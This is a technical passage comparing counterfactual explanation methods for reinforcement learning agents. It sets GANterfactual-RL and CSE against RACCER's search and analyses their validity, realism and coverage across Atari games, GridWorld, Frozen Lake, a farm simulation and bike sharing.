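The discriminator minimizes −L_adv + λ_cls L_cls(real), and the generator minimizes L_adv + λ_cls L_cls(generated) + λ_rec L_rec. In their appendix, Huber and colleagues give the weights as λ_cls = 1, λ_rec = 10 and λ_gp = 10.

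In the Pacman frame where the agent goes left to avoid a ghost, the target action could be RIGHT. During training, the generator receives the frame and the label RIGHT and might return the same maze without the ghost. If D_cls gives RIGHT a probability of 0.8 in the new frame, the classification loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. The generator then receives its own output with the label LEFT and should put the ghost back where it was. Any pixel in this second output that differs from the original frame adds to the reconstruction loss.

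After training, only the first of these passes is used. The user supplies a frame and a target action, and the generator returns a new frame.

The reconstruction loss compares the original frame with the frame the generator produces when it converts the counterfactual back. The counterfactual is only an intermediate step, so the loss does not penalize a large change if the generator can undo it. This makes the loss less strict than Huber and colleagues suggest when they write that it forces the network to change only features relevant to the action. Small changes are usually easier to undo, which is probably why the method works well in practice.

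### Collecting the training states

GANterfactual-RL learns from pairs of a state and the action that the agent chose in it. Recording the agent as it plays gives a poor collection, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, the agent repeats its favorite routes, and it uses some actions far more often than others. Huber and colleagues dealt with these problems in several steps:

- They let the trained agent play but replaced its choice with a random action 20% of the time, which leads it into situations it would normally avoid.
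- They dropped every pair whose action was random, since it says nothing about the agent's policy.
- They removed duplicate states.
- They discarded states from the more frequent actions until all actions had the same number.
- They set part of the data aside for testing.

Balancing can remove most of the data. Huber and colleagues began with 400,000 states per agent. After cleaning, 230,450 remained for the Pacman agent they rewarded for eating blue ghosts. For their "fear-ghost" agent, which they rewarded only for staying alive, 40,580 remained, or about 8,100 for each of the five actions.

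The model trained on 200,000 batches of 16 frames, or roughly 15 passes over the blue-ghost agent's data and about 80 over the fear-ghost agent's. StarGAN normally also trains on mirror images, but Huber and colleagues left these out. Mirroring a face produces another realistic face, but mirroring a Pacman frame may produce a maze that doesn't exist or reverse which action is correct.

For the blue-ghost agent, a model trained on uncleaned data had a validity of 0.45 on the clean test set, compared with 0.59 for the model trained on clean data. The model trained on uncleaned data also left a smaller share of pixel values unchanged (0.50, compared with 0.73).

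### The agent does not check the answer

GANterfactual-RL uses the agent only to label the training states. During training, the discriminator's estimate D_cls takes the agent's place. The generator therefore learns to produce states that the discriminator assigns to the target action. The agent may choose a different action in them, so the method does not guarantee valid outputs.

A user who can run the agent could test each output by running the agent on it and rejecting the output if the action is wrong. Every returned state would then be valid, but some queries would return no state. If the agent's network is accessible, a designer could also use the agent itself in place of D_cls during training, but the method would then lose one of its main advantages, which is that it works for any agent regardless of how it was built.

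The Atari agents observe four consecutive frames, from which they can tell how objects are moving, but Huber and colleagues' model produces only one. To test an output, they gave the agent four copies of the same frame, so nothing in the scene moved. Some outputs may have failed for that reason alone. The training data have a related weakness, because two nearly identical frames can belong to different domains if the ghosts were moving in different directions.

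### The comparison on Atari games

Huber and colleagues compared GANterfactual-RL with Olson and colleagues' design, which they call CSE (counterfactual state explanations). They used three Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents, one of which was flawed because it could not see its own cannon.

In the results, proximity is 1 minus the average change in pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sparsity is the share of pixel values that stay the same, so higher is better. This is the reverse of the formula used for GridWorld. The times are averages per counterfactual.

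| Agent | Method | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, blue ghosts | GANterfactual-RL | 0.59 | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.28 | 0.992 | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Pacman, power pills | GANterfactual-RL | 0.49 | 0.997 | 0.70 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.32 | 0.566 |
| Pacman, fear of ghosts | GANterfactual-RL | 0.46 | 0.995 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| | CSE | 0.20 | 0.992 | 0.32 | 0.020 |
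| Space Invaders, normal | GANterfactual-RL | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.18 | 0.995 | 0.89 | 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | GANterfactual-RL | 0.53 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.17 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL does better than CSE on every measure, and the gap in validity matters most. An agent choosing at random would match the target action 20% of the time in Pacman, which has five actions here, and 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six. CSE barely exceeds these figures except for the blue-ghost agent. GanterFactual-RL is well above them, but for two of the five agents it still succeeds less than half the time.

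Huber and colleagues attribute CSE's low validity to its losses, which refer to the agent's action only in the latent space and so don't tie the finished pixels to a particular action. CSE is also slower because it runs gradient descent for each counterfactual state. Its run times vary widely, with a standard deviation of almost 10 seconds for the normal Space Invaders agent.

The proximity scores look nearly identical because most of the screen never changes, but the amounts of change differ more. For the blue-ghost agent, the average pixel changed by 0.3% of the full range with GANterfactual-RL and by 0.8% with CSE.

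Matthew Olson, who led the work on CSE, also co-wrote the newer paper, and the team reused his published code, so the comparison is less likely to have used an unfairly weak version of CSE. The test sets were too large for the random choice of states to explain the gaps. But the results appear to come from one trained model per agent and method, so they don't show how much validity would vary between training runs.

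The results also don't show a simple link between the amount of data and validity. The fear-ghost agent had the least data and the lowest validity, but the power-pill agent had the most data of the three Pacman agents and its validity was only slightly higher. For Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues skipped the balancing and most of the duplicate removal, and the normal agent still had the highest validity of all.

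### From images to short lists of features

GridWorld, Frozen Lake and the bike-sharing simulation describe a state with a short list of features, so the comparisons with RACCER needed a version of GANterfactual-RL that takes feature lists instead of images. Gajcin and colleagues built one for their library of explanation methods. This version can keep the same losses but needs different layers, because image networks detect patterns among neighboring pixels, and neighboring numbers in a feature list may be unrelated.

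For the bike-sharing agent, whose states have 38 features, Gajcin and colleagues trained their networks on 500,000 states. They list the generator's layers as [128, 128, 128] and the discriminator's as [256, 256], which presumably means three layers of 128 units and two of 256. A generator of that size would have only about 40,000 weights, excluding those for the target action input. Both networks used a learning rate of 0.0001.

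They trained it for 1,000 steps, compared with 200,000 batches for Atari. It is unclear how much less training this was, because the results table gives a pre-training time of 50,000 seconds. That is 50 seconds per step, far too long for one small batch in a network of this size. Either a step was closer to a full pass through the data, or most of the time went into collecting the states.

An earlier test had shown that the method does not carry over perfectly. When Gajcin and Dusparic used GANterfactual-RL to explain fully trained agents, its validity was 0.58 in GridWorld and 0.46 in Frozen Lake, within the range that Huber and colleagues found on Atari. But RACCER's counterfactual states were closer to the originals and changed fewer features, even though only GANterfactual-RL is trained to make small changes. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that this is because GANterfactual-RL was optimized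 for visual tasks.

A likely reason is that small errors have a different effect in a feature list than in an image. A slightly wrong pixel gives a slightly wrong color, which a viewer may not notice. Suppose that in GridWorld, 0 stands for an empty square, 1 for a tree and 2 for a wall. A generator that is halfway between keeping the wall and deleting it outputs a value near 1, and rounding turns the wall into a tree.

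Gajcin and Dusparic also expected the method to work less well on undertrained agents, whose training they stopped after a tenth of the usual time. They reasoned that such an agent's choices are partly random, so its domains overlap and the discriminator can't learn to separate them. Validity fell from 0.46 to 0.20 in Frozen Lake, but only from 0.58 to 0.55 in GridWorld.

It may also be wrong to call a half-trained agent's choices random. These agents learned by DQN, so even a half-trained one normally picks the same action whenever it is in the same state. Its choices may follow no pattern that a network can easily learn.

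### Newer generators

StarGAN dates from 2018, and image generation has since largely moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. No published work appears to use a diffusion model to generate counterfactual states that explain an agent.

The closest work is *Look Back* (2026), which trains a diffusion model on Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. Given what happened, the model generates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, with the same chance events. This is meant to train better agents. An explanation needs the reverse, because the user names a different action and wants to see a state that would lead the agent to take it. A designer could try to generate such states by training a diffusion model on frames labeled with the agent's actions, as Huber and colleagues did with StarGAN.

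Other recent work changes what the generator produces. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a model of the environment that runs backwards to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative sequences of actions rather than alternative states. It handles actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. GANterfactual-RL can't handle these directly because it needs a separate domain for each action.

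The generative method in Gajcin and colleagues' 2026 comparison was therefore still a version of StarGAN, a network designed for editing photographs. A newer generator might not have the weaknesses that this one showed in the test.

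## How often each method produces unrealistic states

Researchers have run RACCER and GANterfactual-RL on the same agents in three studies and counted how many of the returned states were realistic. Gajcin and Dusparic published the first in 2023. Gajcin added two larger tasks in her 2025 thesis, and she and her colleagues studied bike sharing in the August 2026 paper that introduces their library, EARL.

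| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | GridWorld, Frozen Lake | GridWorld (7 features), Frozen Lake (8), highway driving (30), farm (10) | CitiBikes bike sharing (38) |
| Agents | DQN | DQN | PPO |
| Questions | 500 in GridWorld, 400 in Frozen Lake | 100 states for each action | 100 of the 306 states in a run |
| Target action | a particular one | a particular one | any other action |
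| Search methods | tree search | RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind; tree search in the two small tasks only | all three |

In highway driving, the agent controls a car on a three-lane road and observes the position and speed of its car and the four nearest ones. In the farm task, the agent grows a tomato plant. At each step it observes the plant's growth and the weather, then either harvests or applies up to five liters of water. For CitiBikes, Gajcin and colleagues picked the 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed most in value.

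All three works come from the Trinity College Dublin group that built RACCER, and no independent comparison appears to exist. The group tested its own adaptation of GANterfactual-RL, so a low score for that method may be partly due to the adaptation.

### Why search stays within the rules

RACCER returns only states that the environment's own program has produced. Search scored 100% in every task, which Gajcin notes follows from the design. A search that picked its actions at random would have scored the same. A failure would have meant an error in the rule check or the simulator.

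This guarantee depends on the simulator's accuracy. In GridWorld the simulator is the game, so any state it produces is realistic by definition. The farm and CitiBikes simulators imitate real systems, so they can be inaccurate. CitiBikes, for example, imitates New York's bike-sharing system. If a programming error let riders return bikes to full stations, nothing in RACCER's algorithm would stop it from returning states with overfull stations as explanations.

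Search also has to return to the original state repeatedly. The CitiBikes simulator couldn't do this, so Gajcin and colleagues added a function that sets it to any intermediate state. Such a function has to restore everything that affects what happens next. If it restored the bikes at stations but not those in use, every search would start with too few bikes in the city, and the states it found would have the same error.

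### Why a generator breaks the rules

GANterfactual-RL's loss has no term for the environment's rules. The adversarial loss rewards states that resemble recorded ones, so the generator learns which values tend to occur together. But a rule is often an exact condition on several features at once, so a state can break it even if each of its values is ordinary.

Suppose the original day on the farm has a minimum temperature of 12 degrees, an average of 16 and a maximum of 21, and the generator makes the day cooler by lowering the maximum to 15. All three numbers are common in the training data, but the average is now above the maximum. The generator could also lower the maximum to 11, below the minimum.

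The discriminator should learn to recognize such days, but its training makes it bad at detecting near misses. The gradient penalty, the last term of the adversarial loss, keeps the slope of the discriminator's score close to 1, so two states that differ by 0.01 in one feature get scores that differ by only about 0.01. The score therefore can't drop sharply when the average rises just above the maximum, even though the day becomes impossible at that point. On a scale where 40 degrees equals 1, an average 0.4 degrees too high adds about 0.01 to the generator's adversarial loss. If the same output raises the discriminator's probability for the target action from 0.5 to 0.8, the classification loss falls by 0.47. With the weights that Huber and colleagues used, the generator's total loss is then lower when it breaks the rule.

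In GridWorld, the rounding that can turn a wall into a tree can also put two objects on one square. Suppose the program numbers the squares row by row from 0 to 24. In the running example, the agent is on square 21, the wall on 22 and the dragon on 23. The agent could shoot the dragon from square 24, on the dragon's other side. If the generator outputs a position halfway between 21 and 24, the result is 22.5, and rounding puts the agent on the same square as either the wall or the dragon.

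### What the rule checks found

The table gives the share of realistic states for fully trained agents.

| Task and year | What the check requires | GANterfactual-RL | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 2023 | agent and dragon present, trees and walls only in the middle column | 76% | 100% |
| GridWorld, 2025 | agent and dragon present, no two objects on one square | 32.17% | 100% |
| Farm, 2025 | maximum temperature above the minimum, average between them | 50.26% | 100% |
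| CitiBikes, 2026 | bikes held, bikes lent and bikes lacking all within a station's capacity | 82% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, 2023 | agent and goal present | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, 2025 | agent present | 100% | 100% |
| Highway, 2025 | every feature between 0 and 1 | 100% | 100% |

The two GridWorld figures come from separately trained models and different rule checks. Gajcin and Dusparic also kept every output in 2023, while Gajcin kept only the valid ones in 2025. Excluding invalid outputs could lower the realistic share, because an output that barely changes the original board is probably realistic and probably invalid. But this can't account for the whole gap. In 2023, 58 of every 100 outputs were valid and 24 were unrealistic. Even if all 24 unrealistic outputs were valid, 34 of the 58 valid outputs, or 59%, would still have been realistic.

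The two works probably also encoded the board differently. In the 2023 work, RACCER's states differed from the originals in 11% of their features on average. With seven features, changing just one would be a 14% difference, so the earlier version must have had more features, perhaps one for each of the 25 squares. Under that encoding, moving the agent would change two squares, or 8% of the features, and adding a tree would change another 4%.

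The encoding determines which rules a generator can break. With one number per square, two objects can't share a square, but the generator can erase the agent entirely or put a tree outside the middle column. The 2023 check tests for these faults. The seven-feature list has no place for a tree outside the middle column, but the generator can still put the agent on an occupied square. The 76% and the 32% therefore probably measure different mistakes, and the drop between them is not evidence that the method got worse.

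Gajcin and Dusparic attribute the 2023 failures to the generator changing things the agent doesn't control, for example by adding and removing trees and walls. That would make a state hard to reach, but it doesn't explain why the state would fail their check, since trees and walls in the middle column also appear and disappear in the real game.

GANterfactual-RL's 2025 figure of 32.17% is surprisingly low. If a program filled in the seven features at random, with every square equally likely for the agent and the dragon and each middle square equally likely to be empty, a tree or a wall, about 72% of its boards would pass the check. Even if every middle square held an obstacle, 61% would pass. The 32.17% is based on only about 110 valid states, but sampling error accounts for no more than about nine points either way. So the generator put objects on occupied squares, or off the board, more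 often than random placement would.

One possible reason is the restriction to valid states, because the agent may respond to an impossible board with almost any action, including the target one. Olson and colleagues warn of a similar problem in Atari games, where an agent can give the target action a high probability in an image that people immediately recognize as fake.

The generator may also have had too little training. Gajcin used 500,000 states and 3,000 training steps in every task. If each step used one batch, training made about three passes through the GridWorld data and less than one through the farm data, compared with roughly 15 to 80 passes for the Pacman models of Huber and colleagues.

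Another result in Gajcin's thesis suggests that altering features directly doesn't always produce so many unrealistic states. She also tested S-GEN, a method from work on classifiers that returns semifactuals, which are different states in which the agent's decision stays the same. S-GEN edits features with an evolutionary algorithm and scores the results partly on plausibility. When it returned one state per question, 100% were realistic in GridWorld and 82.53% in the farm task, under the same rule checks. Semifactuals are easier to find than counterfactuals because the decision doesn't have to change, but S-GEN never runs the environment either. When it returned three or five states per question, its farm score fell to about 40%, probably because S-GEN then also rewards states for differing from one another, which pushes some of them toward unusual weather.

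In the farm task, GANterfactual-RL had learned part of the rule. It put the three temperatures in the right order half the time, while three temperatures drawn at random from the same range would be in the right order one time in six. Small errors can break the rule on days when the temperature hardly changes, because the three numbers are then almost equal.

The CitiBikes rules are easier to satisfy. A state has to pass 15 comparisons, three at each of five stations, but a half-full station still passes if the generator's bike count is off by several. This may explain much of the higher score of 82%. Capacity is also one of the features, so the generator could increase a station's capacity and then give it more bikes than the real station can hold. The constraints apply to one station at a time, so a state can pass even if the generator has added bikes to the system. Gajcin and colleagues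 attribute the failures to the generator ignoring causal relations between features, but their check covers only a few of these relations. They recommend filtering the generated states carefully.

The highway score is almost no evidence of realism, because the check only tests whether each feature lies between 0 and 1. A state with two cars in the same place can pass, and so will every state from a generator whose outputs always stay in that range.

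The Frozen Lake check is nearly as weak, since in 2025 it only required the state to contain an agent. The agent also observes the goal and the icy squares, and Gajcin kept the ice on the same squares in every game. A state with ice on other squares would pass the check even though it can't occur in her version of the game.

### Looking for a path to the generated states

Gajcin also applied a stricter test. For each state that GANterfactual-RL produced in the two small tasks, she used a genetic algorithm to look for a sequence of actions leading to it from the original state or from a few steps earlier. The algorithm found one for less than 5% of the states. She didn't run the test in the farm and highway tasks, where many features are continuous and the search would have taken too long.

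The 2023 test gave a similar result. Gajcin and Dusparic built a tree of states from the original one and searched it for the generated state. They gave any state missing from the tree a distance of 1, the worst possible score. The average distance was 0.98 in GridWorld and 1.0 in Frozen Lake, so they found almost none of the generated states in the trees.

The Frozen Lake result is more revealing because only the agent moves in that game. On a five-by-five grid, the agent can get between 90% of pairs of squares in five moves or fewer. If the generator had only moved the agent, the genetic algorithm should have found a path to most of its states. Nearly all of them must therefore have changed something that no action changes, such as the goal or the ice, or contained a value that matches no real state. The 2023 figures suggest the same. GANterfactual-RL changed 61% of the features in Frozen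 Lake on average, while RACCER changed 14%, which is about what moving the agent alone would produce. A method can therefore score 100% on the realism check while generating a lake layout that the agent has never seen.

In GridWorld, a failed search is weaker evidence that a generated board is unreachable, because the genetic algorithm could easily miss a path that exists. To reach the board, the agent has to end up on the right square and all five middle squares have to match. Those five squares have 243 possible arrangements, and chance partly determines which one appears.

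The test's design also favors search. RACCER returns each state with the path that led to it, so its states pass automatically, while GANterfactual-RL's states pass only if another program finds a path to them. A fairer test would run the same genetic algorithm on RACCER's states without their paths and count how many it finds paths to. If it found paths to only half of them, the 5% for GANterfactual-RL would be weaker evidence against that method. None of the three works reports such a control.

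A more basic objection is that an unreachable state can still be informative, as the Pacman frame without the ghost shows. GANterfactual-RL is trained without information about which states follow from which, so the test measures reachability, which the method was not designed to ensure.

This defense works for unreachable states in general, but not for the ones GANterfactual-RL produced here. An unreachable state is useful because it can change one feature and leave the rest as they were. In every task where the researchers measured this, GANterfactual-RL changed more features than tree search: 19% against 11% in GridWorld, 61% against 14% in Frozen Lake, and 69% (about 26 of 38 features) against 31% in CitiBikes. A user who sees 26 differences can't tell which of them changed the agent's decision, and in 18% of cases at least one of the differences is impossible.

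For a user who wants to know what the agent responds to, the number of changed features is therefore a more serious problem than the low reachability rate. A generator could in principle avoid changing so many features.

### Realism in game images

Checking whether an Atari frame follows the game's rules is harder, because a program would first have to work out from the pixels where everything is. Huber and colleagues did not measure realism. Olson and colleagues asked people to judge the images from CSE, the older design.

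Thirty participants with no expertise in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates, each played Space Invaders for five minutes. They then rated 30 images in random order, on a scale from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten images were real frames, ten came from the full CSE method, and ten came from the simplified generator that rebuilds images directly from the agent's latent space.

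| Source of the images | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Simplified generator | 1.93 |
| Full CSE method | 4.00 |
| Real game | 4.97 |

The participants weren't fully convinced even by the real frames, which scored about 5 out of 6. The full method's score was about two thirds of the way from the simplified generator's score to the real frames' score. The full method's additional networks clearly made the images more convincing, but the study can't separate their effects.

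Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the ratings of generated and real frames (p = 0.458). They conclude that the generated states looked close to faithful to the game but weren't perfect. The average ratings are almost a full point apart, so the p-value does not show that the two were equally convincing. A p-value this high is surprising for such a gap and suggests that the ratings varied a great deal, but readers can't check this because the results table gives only averages.

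The study measured whether an image looks real, not whether the game could produce it. A blurred alien looks fake even if its position is legal, and someone who has played for five minutes may not notice that a sharp frame shows an arrangement that never occurs. The ratings therefore can't be compared directly with the GridWorld or farm percentages. They also cover only one game, and the method had visible trouble with others. In one image from Q*bert, a game about a creature hopping around a pyramid, the creature is slightly deformed.

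Some faults break a rule outright, such as the Seaquest frame with two submarines. Another appears in Saulières's survey, which compares the outputs of the two generative methods on Ms. Pac-Man. Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the CSE image and only partly visible in the GANterfactual-RL image. The CSE image would fail even the Frozen Lake check, which only requires an agent to be present. It is also a poor explanation, because a user who wants to know where the agent would go can't see where it is. Huber and colleagues suspect that unnatural details in their own images were one reason participants in their user study were not very satisfied with the explanations.

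Even so, an imperfect image can be more useful than a real one. In a second study, Olson and colleagues compared their generated frames with real frames from a recording of 25 million game steps. They chose the closest real frame in which the agent took a different action. The real frames were always faithful to the game, but participants were better at spotting a flawed agent with the generated ones. The closest real frame often differed from the original in many ways, such as aliens missing or added all over the screen. RACCER's states are as faithful as those real frames, but it searches for them near the original state, so they should differ from it in fewer ways. That is hard to confirm for Atari, because all three comparisons with RACCER used short lists of features instead of images.

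## Actions the agent rarely takes, and how many questions each method answers

People often ask about an action because the agent isn't taking it. A well-trained tomato-growing agent harvests only when the fruit is ripe, so on any other day a farmer could ask "why not harvest?" Questions about rare actions are hard for both families of methods, but for different reasons.

A search depends on whether the agent takes the target action anywhere near the original state, while a generator depends on how often the agent takes it in the whole training set. On the day before the fruit ripens, a search needs only one step to find a state in which the agent harvests, even if harvests make up a tiny part of the data. In GridWorld, by contrast, the agent may go LEFT in many games, which gives a generator plenty of examples. But it has no reason to go LEFT when the dragon is at the right-hand edge, so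 a search of that game finds nothing.

### Why a search returns nothing

RACCER returns no answer if the agent would not choose the target action in any of the states the search has reached. Suppose the onlooker in the GridWorld example asks "why not LEFT?" instead of "why not SHOOT?" The agent is in the second column and the dragon is in the fourth, so a well-trained agent would go LEFT only if it ended up in the fifth column. The nearest square where LEFT is clearly its best move is in that column, two rows above the dragon's row. From there, one step LEFT brings the agent directly above the dragon, while going down to the dragon's row takes two steps.

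Getting to that square takes five actions, two UP and three RIGHT, starting with UP because the wall blocks the way right. Only 4 of the 7,776 possible five-action sequences reach it. A level-by-level search would need 1,555 iterations to be sure of trying them, and RACCER stops after 300. With a horizon of four actions, the search could not reach the square in any number of iterations. The fidelity term also steers the search away from these sequences, because every route to the fifth column crosses the dragon's column, where the agent would normally shoot.

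Chance causes further misses. If the agent would take the target action only after a tree grows on a particular square, which happens 25% of the time, a search that samples one outcome misses that state 75% of the time. Sampling ten outcomes reduces the risk to about 6% but takes ten times as much computation.

In the published tests, the number of iterations probably mattered more than the horizon. Gajcin and Dusparic used a horizon of 20 actions, while Gajcin used only 5. Tree search answered almost the same share of questions in Frozen Lake (80.75% and 80.20%), and in GridWorld it answered more with the shorter horizon (84.67%, compared with 75.4%). This comparison is rough because the questions differed.

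### The questions that tree search left open

In 2023, tree search found no counterfactual state for 123 of 500 questions in GridWorld and 77 of 400 in Frozen Lake. Gajcin and Dusparic examined these cases and found that in most, the target action was one that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. Their example is LEFT when the dragon is in the rightmost column.

| | GridWorld | Frozen Lake |
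|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 400 |
| Answered | 377 (75.4%) | 323 (80.75%) |
| Unanswered, and a well-trained agent would never take the action | 80 (16%) | 72 (18%) |
| Unanswered, although an answer should exist | 43 (8.6%) | 5 (1.25%) |

(The paper gives the last figure as 0.0125%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the fraction 5/400.)

Tree search answered 90% of the questions in GridWorld after excluding the 80 hopeless ones, and 98% in Frozen Lake after excluding 72. The rules of Frozen Lake would suggest about that many hopeless questions. When the goal is in the rightmost column, for example, the agent has no reason to go left, and the same holds for the other three edges. If the goal is equally likely to be on any square and each of the five actions is equally often the target, 16% of questions are hopeless in this way. This estimate ignores detours around the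 ice, but it suggests that tree search answered nearly as many questions as it could in this game.

A method that doesn't have to stay within the current game might be able to answer these questions. A generator could move the dragon to the left-hand edge, and the agent would then probably go LEFT. This would be a good answer because it shows that the agent goes left or right depending on where the dragon is. No search from the original state could find it, since no action moves the dragon, so generation should have its clearest advantage here. These 80 questions count against the search if the user wants to know what the agent responds to, but not if they only want to know what it might do next in this game.

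The classification is also based on how a sensible agent would play, but the explanation is about one trained network, which may choose LEFT on a few boards for no good reason. GridWorld is small enough to check every case. Its seven features allow 25 × 25 × 243 = 151,875 combinations, including impossible ones, and a program could record the agent's action in each. The resulting list would show which questions have an answer somewhere in the game. Another program could then work out which of those answers the agent can reach from the original state.

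### What an empty result tells the user

A search can be useful even when it finds no counterfactual state. If it has covered nearly every state within five actions and the agent would not go LEFT in any of them, the onlooker learns that LEFT plays no part in how the agent handles this situation. A developer could learn even more. If a highway agent is close behind another car and the search finds no nearby state in which the agent would slow down, the agent may have a dangerous fault.

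An empty result from RACCER doesn't prove that no counterfactual state exists. The agent may take the action only in other games, or only beyond the search horizon. A valid state may also lie within the horizon, on a branch that the search never expanded or after a chance event that it never sampled. RACCER's output is the same in all of these cases.

A search would be more helpful if it also reported its horizon and how many of the possible action sequences it had tried. Another simple test is to let the agent play on from the original state many times. If it never goes LEFT in 300 games, the user can be about 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1% of games from that state. This test covers only the routes the agent itself takes, but those are the ones that matter for predicting its behavior.

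### What a rare action does to a generator

If the agent chooses an action in 0.1% of 500,000 recorded states, GANterfactual-RL's generator has 500 examples of it. Huber and colleagues cut every action down to the same number of examples. With six actions, that would leave 3,000 states and discard 99.4% of the data, including nearly all examples of the common actions.

Keeping all the data creates a different problem, because training may then use few examples of the rare action. Half a million states with 500 such examples would contain one per 1,000. Each of Gajcin's 3,000 training steps used 512 states in GridWorld and 16 in Frozen Lake. At those settings, training would use a rare example about 1,540 times in GridWorld, or three times for each of the 500. In Frozen Lake it would use one only 48 times, so most of the 500 would never be used.

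The discriminator can also do well on such data without learning when the agent takes the rare action. If it gives that action a probability of 0.1% in every state, its predictions match the overall frequency. The generator's classification loss for the rare action is then −log 0.001, or about 6.9, whatever state it produces. Since no change to the state lowers this loss, the generator can't learn what would make the agent choose the action.

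Recording more games helps, but slowly. An agent that takes an action 0.1% of the time would have to play 8.1 million steps to produce 8,100 examples of it, the number per action that the fear-ghost Pacman model had. The random moves that Huber's team mixed into the recordings may help more. In the GridWorld example, a random move could take the agent past the dragon's column, where it might then choose LEFT.

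The user gets no warning that a state generated for a rare action is worse than usual, unless a program checks the state by running the agent on it.

It is unclear how much rare actions reduce validity in practice, because the published results are averages over all actions. The closest evidence is the lower validity that Huber and colleagues found when they trained on uncleaned data. But that data also contained duplicates, so the imbalance between actions may explain only part of the drop.

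### Two ways to count the answers

Gajcin and Dusparic report that RACCER generates fewer counterfactuals than GANterfactual-RL, but they count every output, valid or not. By their own validity figures, RACCER generates more valid counterfactuals.

| 2023 test | GANterfactual-RL, all outputs | GANterfactual-RL, valid outputs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 100% | 58% | 75.4% |
| Frozen Lake | 100% | 46% | 80.75% |

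In GridWorld, this means about 290 valid states from GANterfactual-RL and 377 from tree search. These totals don't show whether the two methods answered the same questions. GANterfactual-RL could have answered all 123 of the questions that tree search didn't, or none of them. The argument that generators can answer questions that search can't depends on this overlap, which the paper doesn't report.

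Gajcin kept only valid states, so her coverage figures are strict for every method. The figures are based on one question per original state, with 100 original states for each action.

| 2025 test | Questions | GANterfactual-RL | Tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 600 | 18.17% | 84.67% | 79.83% | 74.00% |
| Frozen Lake | 500 | 69.20% | 80.20% | 81.40% | 71.40% |
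| Highway driving | 500 | 65.60% | not run | 100% | 100% |
| Farm | 700 | 25.71% | not run | 32.29% | 35.29% |

A search method has the highest coverage in each task, but the margins vary widely. In Frozen Lake, Rewind answered only 11 more questions than GANterfactual-RL, a difference that could be due to the choice of questions. The gap is by far the largest in GridWorld, where GANterfactual-RL's result is so low that it needs a separate explanation.

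GANterfactual-RL produced 109 valid states for 600 questions, only slightly more than the 100 or so expected by chance. That estimate assumes the questions were spread evenly over the six actions, so that the agent would choose the target action in one sixth of the returned states even if the generator ignored it. This version of the generator may have learned almost nothing about which boards make the agent take which action. In the other three tasks, it did clearly better than chance, which would give 20% in Frozen Lake and highway driving and 14% in the farm task.

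The choice of original states may have made GridWorld harder. Gajcin used only states that came after at least five actions, so that Rewind had earlier steps to search. But her GridWorld agent earned an average reward of 7.83, which implies that it usually killed the dragon with its second or third action. The original states therefore came from unusually long games, while most of the generator's training data presumably came from short ones.

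Coverage was low for every method in the farm task, and the plant's slow growth is probably a more important reason than the number of actions. If the agent uses a certain amount of water only on seedlings, no sequence of five actions leads from a plant that already bears fruit back to a seedling. Gajcin suspects that coverage was low because the agent has more actions to choose from, which leaves fewer states for each, but it has only seven, one more than in GridWorld, where tree search answered 85% of the questions.

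A generator doesn't have this problem, because it can change the growth stage directly. This should help GANterfactual-RL more on the farm task than on any other, but its validity was so low that it still answered fewer questions than either evolutionary search.

### How bike sharing avoided rare actions

The CitiBikes agent has 250 possible actions, so most must be rare. Neither CitiBikes test included questions about the rare ones.

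Gajcin ran the earlier test as a case study in her thesis. She argued that explaining an infrequent action might be infeasible because a similar state in which the agent would choose it might be extremely rare. She therefore used only the agent's four most frequent actions and drew the target action at random from these. This also made GANterfactual-RL's task much easier, because it had to learn only 12 ordered pairs of original and target action instead of the 62,250 that 250 actions would have required.

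GANterfactual-RL, Advance and Rewind all had a coverage of 100% in this test. But the two searches, Advance and Rewind, had an average stochastic certainty of 0.00, so when the program repeated the actions that led to a returned state, the agent almost never ended up choosing the target action. Their returned states were also five actions away, the most the horizon allowed. These states count as answers because the agent would choose the target action in them, but a user who followed the same path would probably not reach such a state.

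In the 2026 test, Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action, and all four methods, including tree search, had a coverage of 99%. This condition is very easy to meet. If an agent chose each of four actions equally often, it would take a different action in 75% of states picked at random from its games, but a particular target action in only 25%. A search that tries thousands of states would therefore almost never fail. Letting the agent play on until it took a different action would probably have worked nearly as well.

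The 99% figure therefore shows that all four methods can find some change of action in a large task. It doesn't measure how they would handle the question "why didn't you send five bikes from station 2 to station 4?" if the agent rarely does that.

### Answers that are both valid and realistic

Every state a search returns is both valid and realistic, so the search's usable share equals its coverage. The usable share for GANterfactual-RL has to be calculated from two published percentages.

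In the 2023 GridWorld test, the usable share is between 34% (if all the unrealistic outputs were valid) and 58% (if none were). Even 58% is well below tree search's 75.4%. In Frozen Lake, all outputs passed the realism check, so the usable share is 46%.

For the 2025 tests, the table's figures are coverage multiplied by the share of realistic states. This assumes that Gajcin measured realism on the same outputs that she counted as covered. Her GridWorld results for a half-trained agent fit this assumption, because 134 of 600 is 22.3% and 73 of those 134 is 54.48%, as she reports. The results for fully trained agents fit less exactly. No whole number of realistic states out of 109 gives her figure of 32.17%, though 35 comes close, so the products in the table may be slightly off.

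| Test | GANterfactual-RL | Best search |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 2023 | 34–58% | 75.4% |
| Frozen Lake, 2023 | 46% | 80.75% |
| GridWorld, 2025 | 5.8% | 84.67% |
| Frozen Lake, 2025 | 69.2% | 81.4% |
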